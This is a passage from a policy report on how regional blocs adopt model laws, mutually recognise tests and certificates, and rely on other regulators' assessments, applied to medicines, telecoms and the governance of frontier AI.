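ITU's help did not always lead to a finished law. ITU (2013) recorded its help with the ECOWAS acts as complete in Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and Niger by October 2013, but four years later Detecon found Niger among the states struggling to align their rules. In Tanzania, ITU had also completed its help on cybercrime and data protection by October 2013, but parliament passed a cybercrime act in 2015 and a data protection act only in 2022. The data protection act may have taken longer because such a law restricts what ministries can do, whereas a cybercrime law gives the police new powers.

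### Medicines and personal data

The *AU Model Law on Medical Products Regulation* covers five critical regulatory functions: approving medicines, monitoring their side effects, checking products already on sale, testing quality and overseeing clinical trials. It was needed because, in a survey cited by Ncube and colleagues, 40 of 46 African countries had some law on medical products, but only 15% of regulators had a legal mandate for all five functions. The model law's drafters took it through regional consultations, a committee of the Pan-African Parliament and an AU legal committee before heads of state endorsed it in January 2016. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, then helped governments review and amend their laws.

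The AU wanted 25 countries to adopt the model law by 2020. Ncube and colleagues, writing in 2021, counted 17 that had adopted or adapted it, though they name only 12. A later survey, *The domestication of the African Union model law on medical products regulation*, found ten regulators that had adopted the whole law or were doing so and eight that were taking parts of it. Tanzania has two regulators, so these 18 also represent 17 countries. The totals match partly by chance, since the survey included adoptions still in progress and its 17 countries do not include Burkina Faso, Lesotho, Mozambique and Rwanda, which Ncube and colleagues name.

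*The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 states had ratified the treaty creating that agency, and that 31 regulators had laws or provisions allowing them to delegate tasks to it. Neither figure counts the countries that have adopted the model law, since a state can have such a provision without adopting the rest of the model law. The two counts may both be 31, or the ratification figure may have been repeated by mistake in the second. About 17 is the safer number for adoption of the model law, well short of the target.

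Every regulator adopting only part of the model law took the provisions on international cooperation and harmonization. They least often chose the provisions on classifying medicines and on an appeals committee.

ECOWAS adopted a binding act on personal data in 2010. The act prescribes the content of national laws and obliges each state to set up a data protection authority, according to Digital Watch's *Economic Community of West African States*. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found in 2015 that 40% of members had a data protection law. In 2021, The Gambia still had neither a law transposing the act nor an authority, according to the World Bank. Nigeria, the region's largest country, passed its Data Protection Act in 2023. ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024) reports that by November 2024 national experts were already approving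 a draft revision of the ECOWAS act.

The AU's own treaty on the subject, the Malabo Convention, covers personal data, electronic transactions and cybersecurity. The Assembly adopted it in June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and did not enter into force until June 2023. African treaties can take effect faster, as the medicines agency's treaty did in less than three years. But a government that waited for Malabo before drafting its own data law would have gone without one for most of the years in which smartphones spread across the continent.

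Binding texts did not clearly outperform the voluntary one. After five years, the binding ECOWAS data act had reached 40% of its members, and the voluntary AU model law had reached about 31% of a much larger and more varied group. These figures are too rough for a firm ranking, but they give little reason to think that a legal duty by itself makes a busy parliament act.

### What the regional AI texts say about frontier risks

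Among the regional AI texts, only the EU's AI Act, a regulation, puts legal duties on frontier developers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

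A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 shows companies how to comply. It lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The frontier treaty proposals list similar risks.

The AU's 2024 *Continental AI Strategy* contains no duties of this kind and does not treat loss of control as a separate risk. Okolo and Raji see the strategy as a foundation for a binding regional instrument. ASEAN's 2024 general guide gives companies ethical principles and advice on managing AI systems. Its 2025 supplement on generative AI focuses on problems such as false information, deepfakes, privacy and bias. It also recommends incident reporting, testing and safety research, which an agreement on frontier AI could use, but following the supplement is voluntary.

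ECOWAS had no AI text in September 2025, when TechAfrica News reported that its Commission was preparing an initiative. Some members have moved ahead on their own. In Nigeria, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. Okolo and Raji find that one of them, on controlling the use of AI, includes ethical principles, risk assessment and penalties but no risk levels or technical specifications. Outside ECOWAS, a Kenyan bill would license AI and robotics, but critics say it lacks effective means of enforcement.

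### Should there be a model law on AI?

Because each country is drafting separately, there is a good case for a regional template. Drafting one costs less than setting up a testing laboratory, and each country can adapt it to its own courts and ministries. Most importantly, a template can give officials a legal right to demand information, without which a developer can ignore even the best-trained official. Under the ECOWAS rule on information, a telephone company could not withhold information by citing business secrecy, and a similar rule would be valuable even to an AI regulator with only four staff.

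The objection is that a hastily drafted template will copy the EU and leave poor states with rules they cannot apply. Guinea-Bissau's telecoms scores show that this can happen. The problem would be worse for frontier models, because even EU member states do not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Only the European Commission does, acting through its AI Office, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If Togo copied that part of the EU's AI Act, its own ministry would have to do work that the Commission does for France and Germany.

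*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It finds that all four countries already have relevant laws on data protection, banking, cybersecurity and consumers, and that the usual difficulty is that oversight is split among several regulators. This is a reason to prefer a short new statute that sets out who is in charge to a long one.

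Their second finding is that an African bank with good internal controls may still have little view into a model it buys, because the supplier holds the test results and technical files. They advise such a bank to seek better contract terms, restrict how it uses the system or formally accept the remaining risk. A ministry that has no contract with the developer is in a weaker position than the bank. Okoro and Radeljić's study makes the objection more plausible but does not prove it, because they worked from documents and invented business scenarios, and they examined whether companies were ready, not whether governments could enforce a copied law.

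A copied law also doesn't change when the original is amended. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an EU amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Okoro and Radeljić still give August 2026 as the starting date. A country that had copied the 2024 version would impose these duties earlier than the EU.

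The objection is therefore strong against copying the AI Act but much weaker against a short law for countries without developers. Such a law could name one responsible authority, require companies and public bodies to report incidents, and require large computing facilities to register. It could also give the authority the right to see any safety documents that a developer has already given to another government, and allow it to use foreign evaluations in its own decisions. None of these provisions would require the authority to test models. The provision on foreign evaluations would probably be the easiest to pass, because every country that adopted only part of the medicines law included its chapter on cooperation.

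Against the tests from the previous section, a common legal text of this kind does as follows:

| Task or difference | Result for a common legal text |
|---|---|
| Know the models | Partly: it creates a right to documents, but developers abroad may not answer. |
| Judge the risks | No: it can only permit the use of someone else's judgement. |
| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: it can bind local hospitals, banks and ministries that use a model. |
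| Share warnings | Yes: a contact point and a duty to report need few staff. |
| Host no evasion | Yes, if nearly all neighbours adopt it. |
| No customs post | Weak for websites, and no help with copies already downloaded. |
| Distant developers | Only where the market is large enough, as in the EU. |
| Rapid new versions | No, unless officials can update the technical parts without a new law. |
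| Harm without approval | No: protection depends on rules where the developers work. |

How well common rules prevent evasion depends heavily on how many states take part. In 2017, eight of the 14 states had not fully implemented the ECOWAS acts, so a company could have chosen any of them to avoid the full rules. This did limited damage in telephone networks, because an operator has to be where its customers are. A data centre for training AI does not have to be near its users, so one parliament's delay could undermine the arrangement for neighbouring states. Governments could reduce this risk by making registration a condition of importing large numbers of chips, which customs officials can often do under existing powers.

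How quickly a common legal text can be updated depends on its drafting as well as on politics. The EU's lawmakers wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into the AI Act but allowed the Commission to change it without passing a new regulation. An African or Southeast Asian model law could likewise leave its threshold to an annex that a regional committee revises every few months. National parliaments would have to agree in advance to thresholds they had not seen, which some constitutions may not allow.

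## Mutual recognition of tests and certificates

Even when countries share the same product rules, someone has to check that products meet them, and many governments have nobody who can. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts tests, certificates or approvals from the others, so a laboratory in one country can check products for several. Regulators have used mutual recognition most for medicines and for goods that a laboratory can measure, such as telephones and electrical appliances.

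### Recognising rules and recognising tests

Under mutual recognition, a state can accept another state's rules or only its testing. The EU's best-known example of recognising rules began when a German company, Rewe, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a blackcurrant liqueur, from France. The liqueur contained 15% to 20% alcohol, but German law required at least 25% in fruit liqueurs. The German government argued, among other things, that weak spirits got people used to drinking. In 1979 the Court of Justice rejected this and held that a member state should normally admit a product that is lawfully made and sold in another. A state could still restrict imports to protect public health or consumers, but in this case a label showing the alcohol content would have been enough to protect consumers.

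The principle of mutual recognition was hard to apply because national officials kept refusing goods that did not meet their own country's rules. In 2019 the EU therefore passed a regulation that requires authorities to give reasons for a refusal and lets companies support their case with a declaration that the product is lawfully sold in another member state.

Recognition of testing requires less of the importing state, which keeps its own rules and accepts a foreign laboratory's finding that a product meets them. The main multilateral model is the telecoms arrangement of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States, China and seven ASEAN members. APEC's *A Guide for Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2015) quotes a clause under which joining the arrangement does not mean accepting the other members' standards as equivalent.

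For frontier AI, recognising another country's rules as equal to its own would give a small country little protection. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) reported that no US federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models, although some US states had passed their own. If Ghana had treated American rules as equal to its own, it would have had to admit almost any model an American company released. Recognising foreign test results instead would leave Ghana free to set its own requirements, but it would first have to write requirements that a laboratory could test.

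### How a telephone tested abroad gets approved

APEC's telecoms ministers agreed on their model arrangement in June 1998, and members began to apply it in 1999. A telephone made in one member economy for sale in another passes through these steps:

1. *Scope.* Governments agree which equipment and which regulations the arrangement covers. APEC's covers all equipment subject to telecoms regulation, including rules on interference, electrical safety, exposure to radio waves and information security.
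2. *Accreditation.* An accreditation body checks that a laboratory has the competence to test against the importing economy's regulations. A laboratory that wants to test for five economies must show competence in the requirements of all five, though one accreditation can serve economies with similar rules.
3. *Designation.* A public authority in the laboratory's own economy, usually the telecoms regulator, nominates it to the other members.
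4. *Recognition.* The importing regulator accepts the nomination and adds the laboratory to its list.
5. *Acceptance.* In Phase I, the importing regulator accepts the laboratory's test report but still issues the approval itself. In Phase II, it accepts a certificate issued abroad.
6. *Correction.* Members tell one another within 60 days about new regulations and changes to their lists of laboratories. A member can challenge a laboratory's competence, and the designating authority can restrict or withdraw its designation.

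Phase I saves a regulator the cost of a laboratory. Phase II also saves the work of the regulator's reviewers, but it requires much more trust, because the regulator must rely on a foreign certifier's judgement as well as its measurements.

EU members can accept each other's certificates for radio equipment because they already share one set of rules. A 2014 directive sets requirements on safety, interference and use of the radio spectrum, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows those standards in full can check its own product, sign a declaration that it complies and attach the CE mark. If it departs from the standards on spectrum use, it must go to a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a member state has nominated. Other states have a short period to object to the nomination. After that, the body's certificates are valid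 in every member state.

National authorities then monitor the products on sale. When one of them restricts a dangerous device, it informs the others, and if nobody objects within three months, every state must act against the device. A small EU state therefore benefits from inspections that larger neighbours pay for.

ASEAN's members started from separate national rules. According to ASEAN, their framework agreement of December 1998 prepared the way for negotiations on electrical equipment, telecoms equipment, cosmetics, medicines and prepared food. Each sector has its own arrangement, and ASEAN's framework text requires states that join one to accept results from the other participants' listed laboratories. Under the arrangement on electrical equipment (ASEAN, 2002), accepting a report means using it as a basis for approvals, licences and checks on goods already on sale, so the importing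 regulator still makes the decision. The arrangement covers new equipment that runs on batteries or mains power and excludes telecoms and medical equipment (ASEAN, 2015). A joint committee decides which laboratories to list. ASEAN's *Listing of the Designated Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2024) includes one in Samut Prakan, near Bangkok, but only for the types of equipment for which Thailand designated it.

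ASEAN has a separate telecoms arrangement with the same two phases as APEC's. States join each phase when they choose, so participation is uneven. Singapore has taken part in both of APEC's phases and Vietnam in the first. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste are not members of APEC. CAICT's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) for Telecommunications Equipment Testing Laboratories with South Korea* (2025) reports that Indonesia launched a recognition arrangement with South Korea on 27 May 2025, which began by accepting two Korean laboratories. The launch came nearly 27 years after APEC's ministers agreed on their model.

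It is unclear how much money or time the telecoms arrangements have saved. APEC says its own arrangement reduces a significant trade barrier in a multi-billion-dollar industry, but its guide gives no before-and-after figures. A saving is plausible because manufacturers no longer have to send samples abroad and wait for a foreign laboratory, but it is limited because a company selling in five countries with different rules still pays for tests against all five. APEC later added a second arrangement that lets members recognise each other's technical requirements as equivalent, which would reduce those repeat tests.

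### Medicines: what happens when regulators disagree

Assessing a medicine involves more opinion than measuring a radio signal, so the EU's mutual recognition procedure for medicines includes a way to settle disagreements. A company with an approval in one member state can apply for the same approval in others. The first state, called the reference member state, updates its assessment report within 90 days. The states where the company now wants to sell, called the concerned member states, then have 90 days to accept the report, and can refuse only because of a potential serious risk to public health. A similar process, called the decentralised procedure, covers medicines that no member state has approved yet.

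If a concerned state objects, a coordination group of national regulators has 60 days to agree. If the group fails, the case goes to the scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency, and the European Commission then makes a decision that binds all the states involved. Few applications get that far. Companies could once avoid the referral by withdrawing their application in the country that objected, which left the disagreement unsettled and patients there without the medicine. EU lawmakers removed this option in a reform adopted in 2004.

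The right to object protects a small regulator, which can accept nearly every report and assign its few specialists to the one that worries it. But the procedure works only because some body can make the final decision. ASEAN has no body that can overrule a national regulator, and ECOWAS and the EAC have none for medicines.

ASEAN's medicines arrangement, signed in 2009, covers only whether a factory meets good manufacturing practice. Members accept inspection reports and certificates from inspection services that a panel of experts has examined and listed. Singapore and Malaysia were well placed to qualify because both already belonged to PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates with a common standard. Members without a listed service can still use the others' reports. For a regulator like Burundi's, which has two factory inspectors, a similar arrangement could replace most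 foreign inspections.

Even strong regulators take a long time to trust one another. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered medicines inspections, but that part went unused for almost two decades. They agreed on a new version in 2017, and the FDA then assessed the inspectorate of each EU member state separately. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and the last in July 2019.

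### What keeps recognition working

Countries that recognize each other's tests and certificates need similar competence, and the American experience shows that they want proof of it country by country. They also need a shared standard for testing, even if their product rules differ. APEC's members use the international ISO/IEC 17000 series for this. A regulator that accepts foreign reports must also have the legal right to do so and a way to check products already on sale. Mainwaring's *Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a presentation published by ITU, lists both among the things to settle before a country joins. Few states can do without these checks, since a false report does harm only after the product goes on sale.

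Laboratories and accreditation bodies can decline in quality after they are recognised, so both are checked repeatedly. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory that tests a telephone, for example, and accreditation bodies from other countries assess that accreditation body. Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke (2026) explain in *The Global Accreditation Experience Index* that the assessments by foreign bodies usually take place every four years, but can come sooner when a body has accredited fewer than four organisations.

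Finally, members need a way to remove a partner that no longer qualifies. The index lists seven economies as suspended at some time, including Nepal, Guatemala and Belarus in 2023, though the international accreditation organisations had not yet confirmed the list. ASEAN now provides for suspension in its arrangements. Its March 2024 arrangement on building materials has an annex on listing and suspension (ASEAN, 2024). The arrangement also preserves each state's regulatory authority, so a government can still act against a dangerous product that has a valid certificate.

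### States with no laboratory to offer

A state without a laboratory can join a mutual recognition agreement as an importer, but its companies must then pay foreign laboratories, and its own scientists get no practice in testing. Products may also go untested against its national rules, because a laboratory in Korea has little reason to seek accreditation for the special requirements of a market as small as Burundi's. Such a state does better to adopt an international standard that laboratories already use.

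A regulator that joins a mutual recognition arrangement gains rights it would not have if it simply trusted a foreign report. Under an arrangement like APEC's, it hears about new rules within 60 days and can challenge a laboratory it doubts. A regulator with four staff could rarely use these rights, but one well-founded challenge would protect every member.

Building a national accreditation system is hard for a country with no competent laboratories. Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke note that an accreditation body must have granted at least one accreditation in each field before it can sign the international arrangement for that field. Such a country therefore cannot sign. Southern and West African states have partly solved this problem by sharing accreditation bodies. One serves 14 countries of the Southern African Development Community, including Tanzania, Malawi and Lesotho, and another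 serves eight in West Africa, including Benin, Senegal and Togo.

The index scores 119 economies whose accreditation bodies have signed at least one of the two worldwide arrangements, one of which covers laboratories and inspection bodies and the other certification bodies. It leaves out 23 economies that had not signed either by July 2025 and 44 with no accreditation body at all. The laboratory organisation's own count, in ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* (2025), is similar, at 122 economies in October 2025 with more than 114,600 accredited laboratories. Sorted by bloc, the index's lists give this picture:

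| Bloc | Members | Covered by a signatory body | Members not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 27 | 26 | Malta |
| ASEAN | 11 | 7 | Brunei, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste |
| ECOWAS | 12 | 5 | Cape Verde, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone |
| EAC | 8 | 3 | Burundi, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Uganda |
| AU | 55 | 29 | 26 states, including most of the ECOWAS and EAC states above |

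Even countries that have coverage may have little of it. Cambodia's score is close to zero because it signed only recently, while Kenya started only in 2018 but already covers 12 fields. Sierra Leone, the only African government backing the Paris Call, and Barbados, which hosted the Bridgetown summit, both lack an accreditation body.

The two arrangements are also merging. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global ACI, took over from the bodies that managed them, and UKAS, the British accreditation body, says that a single arrangement replaces both. Germany tops the index, but its accreditation body, DAkkS, had sent only a letter of intent by April 2026 and was waiting for changes to the new statutes (DAkkS, 2026). Europe's accreditation bodies keep a regional agreement of their own, which 44 of the 47 members of European co-operation for Accreditation have signed (*EA Report to Global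 ACI and REGIONS June 2026*, 2026).

DAkkS notes that an accreditation body's signature does not oblige its government to accept anything, which matters to any AI agreement built on this system. Certificates are recognized abroad only where a state's law, or a contract in a voluntary scheme, refers to the arrangement.

### What an AI certificate proves

Certification bodies already audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. India has adopted it as a national standard. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate shows only that the company has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks. It does not show that any particular system is safe, so a certified developer could still release a model that helps users build a weapon.

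The accreditation chain has hardly reached even certificates for AI management. That field is not among the 18 standard fields that Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke count, so the figure of 119 economies connected to the system is little guide to how many could accredit an AI auditor. In March 2026 the British certifier BSI announced that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). Certifiers would have less reason to seek three accreditations if every market readily accepted one.

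World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certification, disputes and cross-border enforcement. This is weaker evidence that recognition is rare than it seems, because the scoring measures enforcement more than recognition. A country can reach the second-highest of five grades through joint investigations and rulings against foreign providers without having signed an accreditation arrangement.

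Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing or certification body in a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement with Kenya, a qualifying laboratory in Nairobi could certify a system for sale in Europe. The EU has agreements on testing with a few countries, including Australia, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but with no member of the AU or ASEAN. An agreement would have to cover AI before Article 39 could apply.

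Article 39 would also do little for frontier safety. It covers the Act's high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, and the Act lets the providers of many of these systems check their own compliance. General-purpose models need no certificate from a notified body, since the European Commission supervises their developers directly. An agreement on frontier models could still copy the article's rule that a foreign tester qualifies by meeting the same requirements as a domestic one.

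### Could states recognise one another's model tests?

If Burundi required any general-purpose model used in its ministries to come with a report on whether the model helps users make biological weapons, it could accept a report from a listed institute in London, Tokyo or Singapore. The ministry would need one or two people to read the report and check that it covered the right model, and Burundi could still decide for itself whether to buy the model.

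AI testers are not ready for mutual recognition. A safety institute in London and one in Tokyo would have to get similar results from the same model, but the World Internet Conference's assessment points out that different benchmarks and red-team tasks (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour) can lead to different conclusions. Institutes also usually report what they found rather than declare a model safe or unsafe, and some of the most important findings have to stay confidential because they would help an attacker. Institutes from several countries have begun to run joint tests, and in February 2026 their network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. The assessment recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations and moving gradually towards recognising results, the order APEC followed in its two phases.

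AI models also change quickly, and mutual recognition may cope with this better than a treaty that approved each model. Governments would recognise the tester, who could then examine new versions without a new agreement. But reviewing the tester every four years would be too slow, because testing methods change every few months. The developer must also give the tester access to the model. A telephone manufacturer pays for testing because it cannot sell without approval, but an AI company can reach users in Burundi without any test report. Only a large group of buyers, perhaps several governments purchasing together, could give AI companies enough reason to obtain one.

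### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose recognising a country's whole system of supervision. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that apply them to their own developers. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI and concentrates on frontier models.

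Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. International penalties usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. With this condition, a government that broke the restrictions would risk its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing them only by acting together.

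The proposal draws on three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise aviation, and other governments can refuse flights from states with poor supervision. The International Maritime Organization sets rules that countries enforce on ships in their ports. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat those states with caution.

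Companies with valuable secrets would worry about international inspectors. Trager and colleagues reply that domestic regulators would deal with the companies instead, which is a main reason they prefer this model to one based on the International Atomic Energy Agency. To keep powerful states from using certification for political ends, they want a governing board that includes frontier and non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society. This would help, but any board that decides who may trade will come under pressure from its largest members.

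Poor states could fail certification simply because they lack staff. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies directly in states that ask for it, and help spread safe AI technology. This is a fairly good answer for a country with no developers, which would have little to monitor beyond its data centres. FATF's record is less reassuring. It put Nigeria and South Africa on its list for closer monitoring in February 2023 and removed them in October 2025, after both had strengthened their controls. The pressure worked, but foreign partners treated their banks and companies with more suspicion for over two years, and these are two of Africa's best-staffed governments.

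The hardest objection concerns imports, because nothing on a machine part shows which AI model helped to design it, whereas an aircraft carries its country's registration on its tail. Customs officers could enforce the ban on chips far more easily than the ban on goods. The size of the group also matters. If Kenya and its neighbours refused American goods because the United States had no certificate, they would hurt themselves much more than the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and others join later, which seems realistic only if that group includes a market as large as the EU. They also wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later no such organisation exists. The World Internet Conference reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization,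 but does not mention certification among the organisation's purposes.

Recognising tests and certifying countries help with different tasks:

| Task or difference | Recognition of model tests | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Know the models | Partly: a report names the model and version, if the developer applies. | Partly: importers learn what the certified state chooses to share. |
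| Judge the risks | Yes, once testers agree on methods. | Yes, but it judges the supervision and not each model. |
| Set conditions or refuse | Partly: public buyers can insist on a report. | Partly: an import ban is costly for a small state acting alone. |
| Share warnings | Weak, unless members add product alerts like the EU's. | Not by itself. |
| Host no evasion | No. | Yes: an uncertified host would lose trade and chips. |
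| No customs post | Weak for websites, and no help with downloaded copies. | Good for chips, poor for software. |
| Distant developers | Only those that want the report. | Only if the United States and China join. |
| Rapid new versions | Possible, if governments recognise the tester and not each test. | Yes: the certificate does not depend on any one model. |
| Harm without approval | No. | Yes, so far as the developers' own states comply. |

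The EU, ASEAN, the AU, ECOWAS and the EAC may not be the best places to start mutual recognition of AI tests or certificates, since none of them includes the United States or China. APEC includes both, along with seven ASEAN states, and its members have more than 25 years' experience of accepting one another's test reports for telephones. But APEC has no African members, so African governments would need an arrangement open to outsiders, or would have to decide for themselves which foreign tests to trust.

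## Reliance: deciding on the strength of another regulator's assessment

A government can choose which foreign assessments to trust without signing a treaty. Medicines regulators call this reliance. Under WHO's definition, a regulator gives the foreign assessment significant weight but remains responsible for its own decision, so it could not excuse approving a harmful drug by pointing out that European regulators had approved it.

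Reliance is an old practice, and rich countries use it too. Since 1969, regulators in a WHO scheme have issued certificates for importing countries stating whether a medicine is approved in its home country and made in an acceptable factory. Singapore speeds up its decision on some changes to a medicine if one of five foreign agencies has already accepted the same change.

### WHO's principles and the three types of review

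WHO published six principles for reliance in 2021. Regulators of any size may rely on others (universality), and each decides for itself whether and how to do so (sovereignty). Regulators should publish a list of the authorities they trust and their reasons (transparency). National law must permit reliance, although WHO thinks a regulator can often go ahead where the law does not address it (legal basis). Regulators should treat similar products alike (consistency). Both sides need staff with the necessary expertise, because a reviewer who cannot understand a foreign report cannot tell whether it applies at home (competence).

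WHO also recommends that regulators rely on the original assessment rather than on a decision that was itself based on reliance. Otherwise Sierra Leone's regulator might rely on Ghana's, which had relied on the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and only EMA would have read the clinical data.

Another regulator's report is of little use if the company sells a different product locally, so the two products must have the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. The manufacturer has to confirm that they match and explain any difference.

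How much work remains for the relying regulator depends on the type of review, as Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries*, describe for West Africa:

- *Verification.* The regulator checks that the product is the one a trusted authority approved.
- *Abridged review.* The regulator accepts the main findings and reviews only what may differ locally. In West Africa this often means whether the medicine keeps its quality in heat and humidity, and sometimes whether its benefits outweigh its risks for local patients.
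- *Full review.* The regulator assesses all the data on quality, safety and efficacy itself, usually because no authority it trusts has approved the product.

### How confidential reports reach a small regulator

A regulator that wants to rely on an assessment has to be able to read it. Public versions leave out commercial secrets, such as details of manufacturing, and these are often what a reviewer needs to confirm sameness. WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2013, solves this for medicines that WHO has itself assessed and approved for purchase by UN agencies and other buyers, a service called prequalification. WHO (2016) set out the formal terms, including model forms for regulators and companies. The steps below follow WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*:

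1. The national regulator signs a participation agreement. It names the few officials who may see the reports, and each of them signs a confidentiality undertaking.
2. The company applies to the regulator with the same file that WHO approved, lists any differences and pays the usual national fee. It also signs a consent form, one for each country, that lets WHO share its findings.
3. WHO puts its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website that only the named officials can open.
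4. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access and informs WHO and the company within another 30. It remains free to refuse.
5. After approval, WHO tells the regulator about changes to the product that it has accepted, and the regulator reports its own later actions to WHO.

WHO (2018) added a parallel procedure for products that a strict national regulator, such as the FDA, has approved. The company must again agree to let the relying regulator see the reports.

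Approval has been much faster for the products the procedure covers. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* estimated in 2023 that the procedure cut national registration to a median of 90 days, from about two years. WHO reports an average of 71 days for 38 diagnostic tests. In late 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe took 18, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Zimbabwe had needed almost three years for Truvada, but its regulator has improved since then and governments treated lenacapavir as urgent, so reliance does not explain the whole difference.

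The procedure is still small. By the end of 2025, 69 national regulators had joined it for medicines and vaccines. It produced 198 registrations that year across all its branches, including diagnostics and mosquito-control products, or about three for each regulator. Ghana's regulator alone received 1,189 applications for generic medicines in 2023, and for most of them it had no WHO assessment to rely on.

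Opinions differ on how much confidential detail a relying regulator needs. WHO calls a lack of access to complete assessments a potential "major barrier". *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from EMA and the drug industry, considers EMA's public report a good basis for most decisions when the regulator also has the approval letter and a factory certificate. Of the 42 companies surveyed for the paper, 54% named the unredacted report as a hurdle. The companies save work if regulators accept the public version, so they are not neutral judges. Still, the paper may well be right about plain verification, since the regulator mainly has to know that the product is the same. Reviewers in Lusaka can also learn from the full reports how experienced assessors question a manufacturer, which they can't learn from a public summary.

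### Who may serve as a reference authority

Under WHO's principles, each regulator picks its own reference authorities, but few can judge a foreign agency by themselves. WHO's maturity levels help them choose. Assessors score a national regulator on functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and monitoring side effects, then place it on a scale from 1 to 4. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* (Steuerwald, Blair and colleagues, 2025) quotes WHO's description of level 1 as "existence of some elements of regulatory system". Level 3 is a stable, well-functioning system, and level 4 adds advanced performance and continuous improvement.

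West African regulators accept an authority at level 3 or 4 as a reference, according to Owusu-Asante and colleagues. Nine African countries had reached level 3 by the end of 2025: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Rwanda had 11 people regulating medicines in 2013 and now has a system that its neighbours can rely on. Kenya had more staff than Rwanda until recently and has nearly twice as many reviewers, but it is not on the list. A small state can therefore become a reference authority, which matters to governments that fear reliance will keep them permanently dependent.

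WHO applies a harder test to the authorities it recommends worldwide. It used to use the term "stringent regulatory authorities" for the members and associates of an international standards council as of 23 October 2015. A regulator outside that group could not qualify, however good it was. To make the measure fairer and more transparent, WHO has since 2022 evaluated how regulators perform and published a list of those that pass. By the end of 2025 the list had 41 authorities in 38 countries. The newest additions included Indonesia's regulator, but the authorities that WHO's annual report names are all in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia.

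### Does reliance save time? Seven West African regulators

Owusu-Asante and colleagues asked seven ECOWAS regulators how long approvals took in 2023. Four gave times, but only Sierra Leone gave one for every type of product and review. Burkina Faso, Senegal and Togo gave none, partly because some agencies do not record approval times and lack electronic systems.

| Mean days to approval, 2023 | Full review | Abridged | Verification |
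|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, generics | 150 | 53 | 38 |
| Sierra Leone, new substances | 150 | 75 | 53 |
| Ghana, generics and new substances | 56 | 116 | no figure |
| Ghana, WHO-prequalified generics | no figure | no figure | 118 |
| Nigeria, generics | 247 | no figure | no figure |
| Nigeria, WHO-prequalified generics | no figure | no figure | 60 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, generics and new substances | 240 | no figure | no figure |

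Sierra Leone's generics are the best evidence for reliance, because the regulator approved 390 of them that year, whereas its figures for new substances come from only four approvals across all routes. In Ghana, however, the abridged route took twice as long as full review. It exceeded the regulator's 90-day target by about a month, while full reviews finished well within their 180-day target.

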